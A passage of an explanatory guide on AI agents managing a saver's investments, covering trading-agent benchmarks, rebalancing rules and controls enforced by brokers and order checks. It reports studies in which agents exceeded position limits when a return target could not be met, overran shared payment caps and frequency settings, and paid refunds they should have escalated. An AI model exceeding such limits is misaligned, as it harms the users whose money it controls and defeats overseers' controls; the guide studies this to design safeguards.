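Tax can do similar damage. In the US, someone who sells shares at a profit after a year or less pays income tax rates on the gain, and someone who waits longer usually pays less. Suppose the whole 5% return comes from rising prices. If the agent realises every gain within a year and Ana pays 22%, she ends up with about $31,500. If it sells everything after 30 years and she pays 15%, she keeps about $38,200.

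### The November 2026 test of AI traders

Agents could be an exception if they chose trades better than people do, but the most thorough public test so far gives little support to this hope, even though a language model can read far more news than a private investor and doesn't get bored. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six models trade in three periods of US market history: a rally in 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020.

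Each agent started with a simulated $100,000 and chose from 56 large US companies. After every fifth trading day, it received prices, technical indicators and recent headlines, and could place orders for the next morning. It could hold up to ten shares, could not bet on falling prices, and paid realistic trading costs. In "blind" runs, Wang replaced names and dates with codes to make it harder for the models to recognise a period from their training data. The table compares average returns in these runs with those of some simple alternatives.

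| | 2026 rally | 2022 fall | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | −5.3% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | 10.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| All 56 shares in equal amounts | 11.4% | −12.4% | 40.1% |
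| Trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |

The agents did well in 2022 mainly because they held more than half their money in cash. To separate such effects from skill, Wang estimated how much of each return came from exposure to the overall market, smaller companies, fast-growing companies and recent winners. The rest is called alpha, and it should be positive for a skilled stock picker.

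None of the 91 runs, blind or named, had a statistically significant alpha. But a single run is a weak test, because a year of returns is so noisy that only an alpha of about 14% would have been significant. The average alpha over all the runs, which is a stronger test, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. These models' choices therefore probably cost money and almost certainly didn't add much.

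Wang also checked the agents' 9,101 buy and sell decisions by replacing the share in each one with a random share from the same sector on the same day, 1,000 times. An agent without skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and the agents ranked at the 54th. Seven runs landed in the top 5% and six in the bottom 5%. The shares that agents sold beat the S&P 500 fund by 0.32% over the next five days.

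The agents' timing was worse in 2020. On average, they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at the bottom in March, and only 42% by the end of June, after most of the rebound. An agent that did this with Ana's retirement money would have left her with a loss even after the market recovered.

The trend-following rule beat every model's average in 2026 and 2020, but it isn't a good default either. It was the best of five textbook rules that Wang tried, and the other four trailed the S&P 500 fund in 2026. The 2020 returns are also inflated for any strategy that held these shares, because Wang chose today's largest companies, already knowing they had succeeded.

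The test did not include the strongest models available in late 2026. Its six models ranged from a very small open model to mid-size commercial ones, and the agents had no tools, long memories or private data. A better model might pick better shares. But if it relied on public prices and news, professional traders could use the same model with faster data and more money, and their trades would remove much of the advantage before Ana's agent could use it. Agents also could not all beat the market by trading with one another, because Sharpe's arithmetic would still hold.

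### Tests in which agents beat buy-and-hold

AI traders have done better in other tests. In *STOCKBENCH*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models $100,000 each to trade shares in 20 large US companies over 82 trading days in 2025. Eight models returned between 1.1% and 2.5%, beating the 0.4% return from buying and holding all 20 stocks. The researchers nevertheless conclude in their abstract that most models struggle to beat buy-and-hold.

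These leads are small. Kimi-K2, which ranked first after adjustment for risk, beat buy-and-hold by 1.5 points, but the standard deviation of its returns across repeated runs was 1.7 points. The simulation also charged no trading costs. An agent that traded a fifth of its portfolio every day at 0.05% an order would have paid about 0.8 points over the period, roughly half of that lead. When Chen and colleagues tried other dates, every model did worse than buy-and-hold in a falling market and better in a rising one.

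Live arenas avoid the problems of replaying history, because agents trade as events happen. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran four agent designs on five models for two months, trading Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ether. Their results don't support their conclusion that agents consistently beat buy-and-hold. Tesla rose by 46.88%, while the best agent trading it made 40.83%, although that agent earned slightly more relative to its risk than holding Tesla did. One design made 39.66% on Ether but lost 29.15% on Tesla. Putting equal amounts into the four assets and holding them would have made 14.8%, compared with 10.7% for the best combination of agent and model.

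In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) had 21 models trade shares in 15 large US companies for 50 days in the autumn of 2025. All of them returned between 1.8% and 6.3%, but the results table includes no index for comparison. The S&P 500 rose by a little over 5% between the same dates, and only four models made more than 5%. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, 17 models lost money, and the worst lost 58%.

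Yu and colleagues also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its return on shares (a rank correlation of 0.054), but 50 days is too short to tell whether stronger models would help.

The main weakness of all these tests is that they are too short. In Wang's tests, pairs of runs with the same model and period but different random seeds ended 5.2 points apart on average. With the noise typical of those runs, it would take about 52 years of results to show that an agent had a real advantage of 2 points a year. A two-month leaderboard mostly measures luck and how much risk each agent took, and including more agents makes the luckiest one look better.

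Replaying older periods gives more data, but the model may remember what happened. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved in particular weeks of 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. Memory didn't seem to help the agents much in this test. Showing them real names raised their returns by 1.3 points on average and also raised their exposure to the market. A different prompt might draw more on what a model remembers.

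A backtest can show a false profit if it lets the agent trade on news before it was published. Suppose a company announces good results at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so the agent can "buy" at the 16:00 price using news that nobody had yet. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% a trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07% a trade when each headline appeared at its real publication time and orders went through the next morning.

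With the timing corrected, news helped the agents little. They preferred shares with positive headlines, but two of the models earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines. If a vendor shows Ana an impressive backtest, she should ask when the agent saw the news, how much trading cost, and how the result compares with an index fund with the same risk.

### Who has gained from automated investing

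Automation can still help investors who start with badly arranged portfolios. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi studied customers of an Indian broker that introduced a portfolio optimiser. The tool analysed each customer's holdings and proposed trades to balance them better, which the customer could carry out.

Customers who held fewer than five stocks before adopting the tool became more diversified, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned higher returns. Those who held more than ten gained almost no diversification and traded more, but their average performance didn't change. The tool reduced but didn't eliminate some common mistakes, such as selling winners too early and chasing recent trends. Customers chose whether to use the tool, so it's harder to be sure how much of the change it caused.

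In *Who Benefits from Robo-Advising?* (2020), Rossi and Stephen Utkus report a similar pattern at a large US service that combined software with human advisers. The service moved clients out of individual shares and expensive active funds and into cheap index funds. Clients earned more for the risk they took, mostly because they took less risk. Those with little investment experience, a lot of cash or a habit of frequent trading gained the most.

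Ana has one company's shares and a lot of cash, so she resembles the people who benefited in both studies. Most of their benefit came from spreading their money more widely, which didn't require software that could predict prices. An agent can do this in a few trades. After that, it is mainly useful for keeping the portfolio near its target without unnecessary trades.

### How far the mix can drift

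The agent can use the loss formula behind the 31% default to judge how urgent it is to rebalance, meaning to restore the intended mix after prices move. With a gamma of 5 and volatility of 16%, the yearly loss is 0.064 × drift², where drift is the stock share's distance from its target. A five-point drift loses 0.016% a year, or $1.60 on $10,000, and a ten-point drift loses $6.40.

Correcting it can easily cost more. To reduce the stock share by five points, the agent would sell $500 of a stock fund. If the fund had risen 20% since Ana bought it, the sale would bring forward about $12.50 in tax at a 15% rate. Frequent rebalancing in a taxable account is therefore hard to justify.

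The formula alone would allow very wide bands, but Ana also needs the risk to stay close to what the agent told her. If the market halved, she would lose about $1,500 of every $10,000 with 30% in stocks, and $2,000 with 40%. A band of five points either side of her 30% target keeps that loss between $1,250 and $1,750, which is close enough to what she was told. Five points is a common convention, but the evidence gives no reason to prefer it to four or six.

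The agent can check the band every three months. Checking daily would rarely change the result and would sometimes trigger a trade after a swing that soon reversed.

Ana's default portfolio needs even less attention because the balanced fund rebalances itself. The agent only has to watch the split between that fund and her short-term government debt. If she starts with $5,000 in each, her overall stock share stays within the 25–35% band unless the fund gains 40% more than the debt or falls about 29% behind it, so years could pass without a rebalancing trade.

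### A default trading rule

| Event | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Ana adds or withdraws money | Fills her emergency fund and known spending first, then uses the rest of the deposit, or the withdrawal itself, to move the long-term mix towards its target |
| The stock share is outside the band at a quarterly check | Rebalances, using interest, dividends and new deposits before selling anything |
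| Ana changes a goal, a date or her answer about losses | Recalculates the mix and explains the new trades |
| A planned expense comes within five years | Moves the money for it out of stocks in stages |
| A fund closes, changes what it invests in or raises its fees | Looks for a similar broad fund and compares the saving with the cost of switching |
| A price moves, a headline appears or the model makes a forecast | Doesn't trade |

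If a rebalancing sale would create a tax bill, the agent should sell only enough to return to the edge of the band, because correcting the last few points is worth little. Otherwise it can return all the way to the target.

Suppose the balanced fund falls by a third, as it did in 2007–09. Ana's $5,000 in the fund becomes about $3,330, her government debt is still worth $5,000, and her stock share drops to 24%. The rule requires the agent to move about $830 from the debt into the fund, which is the opposite of what Wang's agents did in March 2020. Before it buys, the agent should check that Ana still has her job and a full emergency fund. If she has started living on her savings, the agent should leave the $830 in government debt.

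The agent should do the same calculation before switching funds. Moving $5,000 from a fund that charges 0.20% a year to one that charges 0.05% saves $7.50 a year. If the holding is worth a fifth more than the user paid for it, selling it brings forward about $125 of tax, and the lower fee would take nearly 17 years to save that much. The agent should put new deposits in the cheaper fund and keep the old holding, unless it is in an account where switching is untaxed.

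The last row of the table will probably be the hardest to follow, because a model can produce a plausible reason to trade at any moment. Bad news about a company is one example. The shares that Wang's agents held after a bad headline beat the S&P 500 fund by 1.09% over the next 20 trading days, so selling them would not have protected anyone. A new version of the model isn't a reason to trade either, even if its assessment of the market differs from the old one's. If the agent finds something that seems important, such as a likely merger of Ana's employer, it can tell her without placing an order.

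## Enforcing the default outside the model

Ana's agent should ignore headlines and forecasts and keep about 30% of her long-term money in stocks. A developer can try to secure this in five places:

| Layer | How it could keep Ana's stock share near 30% | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains the model to prefer such portfolios | The model meets an unfamiliar situation, or a new version behaves differently |
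| Prompt | The instructions give the target and the band around it | The model misreads them or follows a conflicting instruction |
| User settings | Ana sets a risk slider to 2 out of 5 | The software passes the setting to the model only as advice |
| Order check | A separate program rejects any order that would take the share above 35% | The agent can reach the broker without going through the program |
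| Account limit | The broker accepts orders only for named funds | The broker doesn't offer the limit, or someone with access to the account changes it |

Training can get fairly close to full compliance. In *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026) trained a portfolio program (not a language model) to follow six rules about what it could hold. When they trained it only for returns, it broke at least one rule on 96–98% of days in the test period. Penalising breaches during training cut this to 33.4%, and directly rewarding the estimated chance of compliance cut it to 4.8%, which is still about 12 trading days a year.

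Prompts are easier to change, but small edits can have large effects. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) moved one sentence about trading fees from the eighth paragraph of a prompt to the first, and the share of the agents' reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. When another prompt let agents "allocate up to 33%", some treated the maximum as a target and kept trading to return to it. An instruction to hold at most 35% in stocks could likewise push Ana's agent to hold the full 35%.

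An order check doesn't depend on how the model interprets its input. In *BiasMix-Finance* (Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), three models drafted fund portfolios under numerical caps on volatility, fees and concentration, with prompts that nudged them towards fashionable investments. The drafts broke at least one cap 67.2% of the time. Having a model criticise its own draft, or choosing the best of five, usually helped, but even the most successful combination failed 47.6% of the time. A program then replaced each faulty draft with the nearest portfolio that met the caps, and no breaches remained.

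### The record of two trading fleets

Barton and colleagues work at DX Research Group, which runs trading platforms for AI agents. Their September 2026 paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, covers two of the group's fleets.

In the first, which ran for 21 days from 26 February, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 vaults. Each vault was a blockchain account that one agent traded. The agents chose among 12 memecoins, tokens whose value depends mostly on online attention, and paid 2.3% on every trade. The median vault returned about 49 cents for each dollar put in, and 16.2% of vaults made a profit.

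The second fleet, which had 500 to 599 agents over its life, traded perpetual futures from June to August. These contracts have no expiry date and let a trader take a position several times larger than the money behind it. Most accounts held a simulated $10,000 and traded at live prices, while a few users traded small amounts of real money. By 26 July, the fleet had lost a combined $217,000, most of it simulated.

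Users of both fleets had five sliders for preferences such as risk tolerance and trading frequency, and a box for a written strategy. The findings about leverage come from the second fleet. At five times leverage, $1,000 backs a $5,000 position, and a move of about 20% against the position wipes out the $1,000. The exchange closes the position shortly before that point, which traders call liquidation.

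Each step up on the risk slider raised leverage by 0.425 on average, so moving from 1 to 5 added about 1.7. Market volatility made almost no difference to leverage. The researchers sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how volatile the market had been over the previous day. Median leverage was 5x in every group, although the most volatile markets were 5.7 times as volatile as the calmest. At 5x leverage, a typical daily swing would change the trader's stake by about 8% in the calmest group and 43% in the most volatile. Between those two groups, the share of positions liquidated rose from 0.7% to 4.3%.

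Of the 205 liquidations, 128 (62%) came from agents that used a momentum strategy, which buys what has recently risen, with the trading-frequency slider at 5. These agents held roughly 11% of positions. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting held 411 positions and had no liquidations.

The developers tried to make the agents more careful by requiring them to calculate and state how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but chose the same position sizes. Those that stated the distance were liquidated more often (5.8% compared with 1.2%). Barton and colleagues think that agents tended to state it when they were already planning an aggressive trade, so stating it probably didn't cause the extra liquidations.

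They conclude that limits belong in the order path, the software that sends the model's decisions to the market. The order tool should reduce leverage when volatility rises and should never open a position without its protective exit. In a paired comparison, an automatic exit at a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved results by 0.39% per position, mostly by preventing liquidations, though it didn't make the fleet profitable. This software also needs testing. In one 48-hour window, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective exits.

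A slider doesn't always work as a limit. In the first fleet, the sliders constrained what a written strategy could make an agent do. In the second, agents often traded far more than the frequency slider allowed because their written strategies required it. Someone who sets a slider to "low" can't tell from the screen whether it will limit the agent.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Users chose their own settings, so those who picked the riskiest ones may have differed in other ways. Nearly all the active agents in the second fleet used the same model, and 205 liquidations is a small number to divide among many combinations of settings. The simulation left out funding costs, assumed that every order went through at the displayed price, and liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would have. The researchers also built the platforms they were assessing, although they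 report their losses plainly and retract three of their earlier results.

### A prompt that did reduce risk

In the November 2026 benchmark that found no stock-picking skill, Wang added one sentence to the prompt telling GPT-5.6 Luna to hold at least 30% in cash whenever the benchmark labelled the market uncertain or "risk-off". The agent traded nine large stocks and index funds over three periods, with two runs per period with the rule and two without it. The rule cut the average share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points, with a drop in all six pairs of runs, and reduced the largest fall from a peak by 9.4 points. A simpler rule, to hold 50% in cash at all times, cut the stock share by 49.6 points. Neither rule changed returns measurably.

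This is compatible with the failure in the second fleet, because the two instructions differed. Wang's rule specified what to hold and included a number that the model could compare with the portfolio in its prompt. The fleet's instruction required a calculation but didn't specify what position size the result allowed. When the fleet's users named a specific leverage in their written strategies, the agents followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. A clear number in a prompt can therefore set an agent's usual level of risk.

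A model that follows a numeric rule may still break it when the rule conflicts with another goal. Wang's basic prompt described the task without prescribing a trading style, so little in it conflicted with the cash rule. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested such a conflict. Eight models managed a simulated portfolio for 30 rounds, with a limit on position size and a return target that rose every ten rounds. No model broke the limit in the first ten rounds. In the next ten, no permitted trade could reach the target, and the models broke the limit in 87.5% of their decisions on average. When the target stayed at its original level, they never broke the limit.

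In separate one-off decisions, all eight models refused when the user openly asked them to exceed the position limit. Yet two of them exceeded it more than 90% of the time when they had only a return target. A reviewer who tests an agent by asking it to break its rules could miss this problem. The models were older than the best ones of late 2026, and the target was impossible by design, so Ana's agent wouldn't necessarily fail this often. But if a developer tells it to earn 8% a year, it faces the same conflict between target and limit whenever markets have a bad year.

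Wang recommends setting cash and exposure limits in both the prompt and the account, which makes sense for Ana. The prompt helps the agent plan trades that fit the default, and the account limits apply if the agent tries something else.

### A $450,000 mistake

In February 2026, an experimental agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger about $300 in crypto tokens but sent its entire holding. Nik Pash, the OpenAI employee who built it, explains the cause in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he posted under the name pashpashpash.

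Pash had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 in it. Strangers then created a token in its name and gave it 5% of the supply, or about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the tokens and sending them to people who begged for money online.

Then its session crashed because a software tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. From these it learned that it had been giving tokens away, but not that it already owned 52 million. When someone asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 of tokens, checked its balance, assumed it had just bought the full 52 million, and sent them all.

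Pash valued the tokens at roughly $450,000, and SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* valued them at $441,000. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) gives about $250,000, based on the agent's own account. No attacker was involved, and according to Finder, the agent's instructions included the words "make no mistakes".

A $500 limit on each transfer or a rule against paying strangers would have stopped the payment, whatever the agent believed about its balance. A separate account may not limit losses to what the user deposited. Pash put in only $50,000, but the agent could lose far more because other people had added to the wallet. A limit that exists only in a conversation can disappear when the session ends, as the agent's knowledge of its balance did.

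### Controls on payments

Payment limits need to cap the running total as well as each payment. In one test in *EAIR* (2026), several agents in a simulated company could each approve payments of up to $20 but shared a quarterly cap of $40. They exceeded the shared cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those, each payment was permitted on its own. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, checks daily, weekly and monthly totals, including payments approved but not yet complete.

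An enforced cap limits the damage from an agent's wrong decision but doesn't prevent the wrong decision. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a customer service agent that could refund at most $500 at a time. An operator asked it for an immediate $1,200 refund, and the cap held in all 60 runs. But in nine of the study's transactions, agents paid a refund within the cap when they should have paid nothing and passed the request to a person.

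A list of approved payees stops money from going to strangers, as long as the bank or broker checks the payee when it sends the money. If the check happens earlier, the details can change before payment. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, simulated 36 unauthorised actions, such as swapping the recipient after approval or using the same approval twice. Checks in the software that ran the agent let 20 through. An independent program blocked all 36, because each of its approvals covered one exact payment and expired after a single use. The test used no live model, and the result follows almost directly from the design, so it confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't predict how often attacks would succeed in practice.

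Approved payees can still overcharge. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) recorded 141 scams, of which 112 were repeat charges or prices above the listed ones. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent already owned, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid every time. An agent that makes purchases therefore needs a program that compares each charge with earlier receipts and the listed price, particularly if the developer might switch to a cheaper model.

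A delay on large transfers gives the user time to notice a mistake and cancel. Gong and colleagues suggest a similar waiting period before a large increase in an agent's authority takes effect, though they didn't test it. The delay should apply only to transfers the agent starts, because if Ana lost her job, she would need to reach her own money at once.

### Controls on holdings

A separate account is the simplest way to limit what an agent can trade, and several platforms offer one. Finder's August 2026 review found that Coinbase also lets customers cap the agent's capital and the size of its trades, and choose which assets it may use. The review lists no such caps for Robinhood.

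Designers need to adapt position limits from research before using them. Kukreja and colleagues' conservative profile allows at most 25% in any one fund. Ana's default would break this limit because it puts half of her long-term money in one balanced fund, even though that fund holds thousands of stocks and bonds. The limit should depend on what a fund holds. The same profile's 6% volatility cap suits Ana better, since a portfolio with 30% in stocks has a volatility of about 5%.

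*OpenPM* (2026) describes a system that turns a written mandate into fixed limits before trading starts. If the mandate is unclear or contradictory, the system uses a "balanced" preset, which allows up to 10% in each company. Given Ana's four words, it would put money she might need next month into shares. Her agent should not have permission to buy anything until she says what the money is for.

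The list of permitted holdings should name specific funds, because a category such as "low-risk funds" would leave the model to decide what belongs in it.

For a saver like Ana, the ban on borrowing should be absolute. The broker can enforce it by giving the agent a cash account, in which customers can't borrow to buy shares, and by switching off options and short selling. Tests of a model's behaviour are a poor substitute for these controls. When Wang gave three models accounts that allowed them to borrow, none did, yet the agents in the second fleet routinely used five times leverage.

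Loss limits need more care. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a trading system with two kinds. One closes any position that has lost too much, and the other stops the agent from opening new positions after the account's total value falls sharply. The first kind makes sense for a leveraged bet that could lose everything. If applied to a broad fund, it would sell the fund after a crash and could leave Ana in cash during the recovery. The second kind suits her better because it gives her time to check her circumstances without forcing a sale.

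Stopping the agent should also leave Ana's holdings unchanged. In the first fleet, pausing an agent and liquidating its vault were separate controls. The broker should cancel her unfilled orders, refuse new ones and withdraw the agent's access, but sell nothing. Her funds would then rise and fall with the market, as they would without an agent. This is safe only because she has no borrowed money in the account. A user with a leveraged position would also need a protective exit that the broker keeps active after the agent stops.

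### Ana's default as a table of limits

Suppose Ana has confirmed that $18,000 is for emergencies, $12,000 is for a car in two years and the other $10,000 is for the long term. The first two amounts stay in insured savings that the agent can see but not move. Her $20,000 of employer shares stays in an account where the agent can't place orders.

| Limit | Ana's default | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
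| Money the agent can trade | $10,000, in a separate account | Broker |
| Permitted holdings | One named balanced index fund, one named fund of short-term government debt, and insured cash | Broker, or an order check |
| Share in stocks | Target of 30%; no order may take it further outside the 25–35% band | Order check |
| Size of each order | $1,000 | Broker, or an order check |
| Total orders | $2,000 in any three months, counting purchases and sales | Order check |
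| Borrowing, options and short selling | None | Broker |
| Payees | Ana's own current and savings accounts | Broker |
| Transfers out | $500 a day and $1,000 a month; anything larger waits 24 hours, and Ana can cancel it | Broker |
| Loss pause | No new orders once the account is $1,000 below what she has paid in, until she confirms that she still has her job and her emergency fund | Order check |
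| Stop | Cancels unfilled orders and withdraws the agent's access; sells nothing | Broker |

Ana approves the two opening purchases of $5,000 herself because they exceed the order limit. After that, the largest trade her agent should need is the $830 move from government debt into the balanced fund after a fall of a third. The sale and the purchase are each under $1,000 and together come to $1,660, which is within the three-month total. An agent that began trading on headlines would soon reach that total.

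The loss pause takes effect when the balanced fund has fallen about 20%, if the government debt holds its value. The stock share leaves its band only after a fall of about 29%, so Ana would confirm her circumstances before the agent bought anything in a crash. The dollar amounts are judgements, and a developer should scale them to the account's size.

Few brokers will offer every control in the table. The developer can build the missing ones into an order check, but the check works only if it alone holds the credentials for placing orders. If the agent can read those credentials or edit the check, it can bypass the limits as easily as it could ignore instructions in a prompt. To test each limit, a reviewer should bypass the model, send the check or the broker an order that breaks the limit, and confirm that the order fails.

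## Authorising a departure from the default

Suppose Ana has since sold her employer's shares and told her agent that she is fairly bold, so 80% of her long-term money is now in stocks. Of her $60,000, she has $24,000 in a broad stock fund and $36,000 in safe holdings: $18,000 for emergencies, $12,000 for a car in two years, and $6,000 in short-term government debt. After reading about chip makers, she tells the agent to move $18,000 of the safe holdings into a fund that holds only semiconductor companies.

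The limits on Ana's account would block the order, because the fund isn't on the list of permitted holdings and the amount is far above $1,000. But it's her money, and she may change her mind. The product therefore needs to let Ana, but not the agent, widen the limits.

### What a departure changes

The size of a transaction is a poor guide to how much permission it needs. Moving $18,000 between two insured accounts changes almost nothing, while Ana may never recover a $500 payment to a stranger. It makes more sense to sort departures by what they change:

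| What changes | Example | What the agent needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | A permitted fund closes, and the agent holds the proceeds in insured cash | Nothing, but it notifies Ana |
| Total risk | Stocks rise from 30% to 50% of her long-term money | One approval, after she sees the possible loss in dollars |
| Concentration | More than 10% of her savings goes into one company or industry | A fresh suitability check, a 24-hour wait, then approval |
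| Access to the money | A loan fund allows no withdrawals for five years | A fresh check of her dates and reserves, a 24-hour wait, then approval |
| Payee | The agent pays someone new | Approval on the bank's own screen, a 24-hour wait above $500, and a second person for very large sums |
| Borrowing | The agent buys shares with a loan from the broker | The agent can't get this permission; Ana has to apply to the broker, where an employee reviews the application |

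The thresholds are judgements. A request that changes several things has to meet the requirements in every row that applies. The software should also add up related orders, so that two purchases of $9,000 need the same permission as one of $18,000.

A fresh suitability check repeats only the questions that the request depends on, such as when Ana needs the money and what else she could live on. The second person could be a relative she named in advance or a trained employee of the firm. US brokers already ask customers to name a trusted contact. The broker can call this person if it suspects fraud, but the contact has no power over the account. Giving a relative a veto would be much more intrusive, so most adults should have this arrangement only if they ask for it.

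Ana should never need permission to stop the agent.

### Powers that a general instruction doesn't give

Human brokers and agents also work under broad instructions, but long-established law requires more specific authorisation for some decisions. Under FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, a broker may use discretion only if the customer has authorised a named individual in writing and the firm has accepted the account in writing. The firm must then promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and review the account often for excessive trading.

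The rule makes an exception for the time and price of a trade, which the broker can choose without written authorisation if the customer has chosen the security and the amount. This exception lasts until the end of the business day unless the customer signs for a longer period. If Ana told her agent to buy $500 of a particular fund at a good moment, she would probably mean today or tomorrow, so the agent shouldn't still be waiting months later.

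FINRA also rarely lets firms treat silence as consent. A firm can do so when moving customers between money market funds, but only in a few situations, such as a fund merger. It must send customers a letter comparing the funds' fees and goals, then wait at least 30 days. If a swap between two similar funds needs that much care, an agent can't treat Ana's failure to object as permission to buy a semiconductor fund.

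The requirement to name an individual doesn't fit software well. If Ana authorises an agent and its developer then replaces the model, she has a different delegate under the same name. Her authorisation should at least identify the company, product and model. If the model changes, the developer should ask her to renew any permission beyond the default.

Powers of attorney are closer to Ana's situation, because they let one private person manage another's affairs. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law from 2006 that more than half of US states have adopted, an agent has some powers only if the document expressly grants them. In Utah's version, *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024), these include making gifts, changing who will receive an asset on the owner's death, creating or changing a trust, and delegating the authority to someone else. In Vermont's version, which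 FindLaw reproduces, an agent who isn't the owner's spouse, ancestor or descendant also can't use the power to acquire an interest in the owner's property unless the document allows it. These limits apply even if the document grants authority to do everything the owner could do.

These powers can permanently take property away from its owner, and someone who signs a broad form may not have considered them. "Look after my savings" is broader and vaguer than most such forms. Ana's agent shouldn't read it as permission to pay other people, change the beneficiary of her pension, give another agent access to her account, or buy a product that earns the agent's developer a commission. Neither the FINRA rule nor the Act was written for software that a customer connects herself, so a designer would be applying their reasoning by analogy rather than complying with them.

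### A scope that software can check

Written permission only restrains an agent if a program can compare each action with it. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec describes a suitable format, called a scope of autonomy. The scope states which goals the model may pursue, how much time, money or access it may use, and when it must stop and ask. The model must stay inside the scope even if leaving it seems to be in the user's best interest. The model can propose a wider scope, but the original user or developer must approve it.

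The Spec suggests recording the scope in fixed fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost, the latest time and any other conditions. Every scope needs a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the model does nothing until someone confirms a new scope. If the model passes work to other agents, they operate under the same limits. In the Spec's example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline.

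The record alone doesn't prove to a shop or a bank that the user agreed to it. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply that proof, and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in securely. The protocol uses mandates, which are digital documents that someone signs with a secret key, so that any later change is detectable. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how an agent buys something while the user is away:

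1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. One describes what it may buy, and the other limits how it may pay.
2. A trusted screen shows the user these limits, and she signs them. Ordinary code has to run this screen, not a language model. The mandates also identify the agent's own key, so another agent can't use them.
3. The agent finds something to buy, and the merchant signs a description of the items and the price.
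4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that exact purchase. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the merchant's description, so they are useless for any other purchase.
5. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment against her limits and releases a credential for it. The merchant checks the purchase in the same way.
6. The agent receives signed receipts for the purchase and the payment.

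If the user is present, she can skip the open mandates and sign the closed ones herself. PayPal, describing an earlier version, calls roughly the same two stages the Intent Mandate and the Cart Mandate.

The limits in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include a range for each payment, a total budget, a list of payees, a frequency and a range of dates. In one worked example, the user allows up to $200 at a single merchant for one hour, and the agent spends $199. The specification defines the payment range in cents, but an example gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. If two companies' programs interpret that field differently, a limit could be wrong by a factor of 100, so a reviewer should test it with a real payment.

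An agent with a signed mandate could also try to use it twice. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the companies that check mandates should also track which ones an agent has used.

AP2 deals with purchases from merchants and has no built-in limit on volatility or on the share of someone's savings in one industry. Developers can define new limits, so a broker could add both. A harder problem is that the agent writes the first draft, so if it misunderstands Ana, she may sign an accurate record of a plan she didn't want.

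### Ana's semiconductor fund

Ana's request would change her total risk and her concentration, so it needs a new check, a waiting period and an approval. The agent first works out how the fund would affect her whole portfolio. She has 40% of her savings in a stock fund with a volatility of 16% and the rest in holdings that barely move, so her portfolio's volatility is 0.4 × 16% = 6.4%.

The $18,000 is 30% of her savings. Suppose the semiconductor fund has a volatility of 30% and a correlation of 0.8 with the broad stock fund. The new variance has one term for each fund and one for their tendency to move together:

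variance = (0.4 × 0.16)² + (0.3 × 0.30)² + 2 × 0.8 × (0.4 × 0.16) × (0.3 × 0.30) ≈ 0.0041 + 0.0081 + 0.0092 = 0.0214

The square root is 14.6%, so the purchase would more than double her volatility. Putting the same $18,000 into her broad fund would raise it only to 0.7 × 16% = 11.2%. So 4.8 points of the 8.2-point increase come from holding more stocks, and 3.4 come from choosing a single industry.

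The agent can estimate a bad loss by multiplying the semiconductor fund's correlation with the market by the ratio of their volatilities, which gives 0.8 × 30/16 = 1.5. The fund therefore tends to fall 1.5 times as far as the market, so it would lose about 75% if the market halved. US technology shares fell by a similar amount, about four-fifths, between 2000 and 2002.

| | Now | With $18,000 in the fund | With $6,000 in the fund |
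|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio volatility | 6.4% | 14.6% | 9.0% |
| Typical swing over a year | $3,840 | $8,780 | $5,390 |
| Loss if the market halved | $12,000 | $25,500 | $16,500 |
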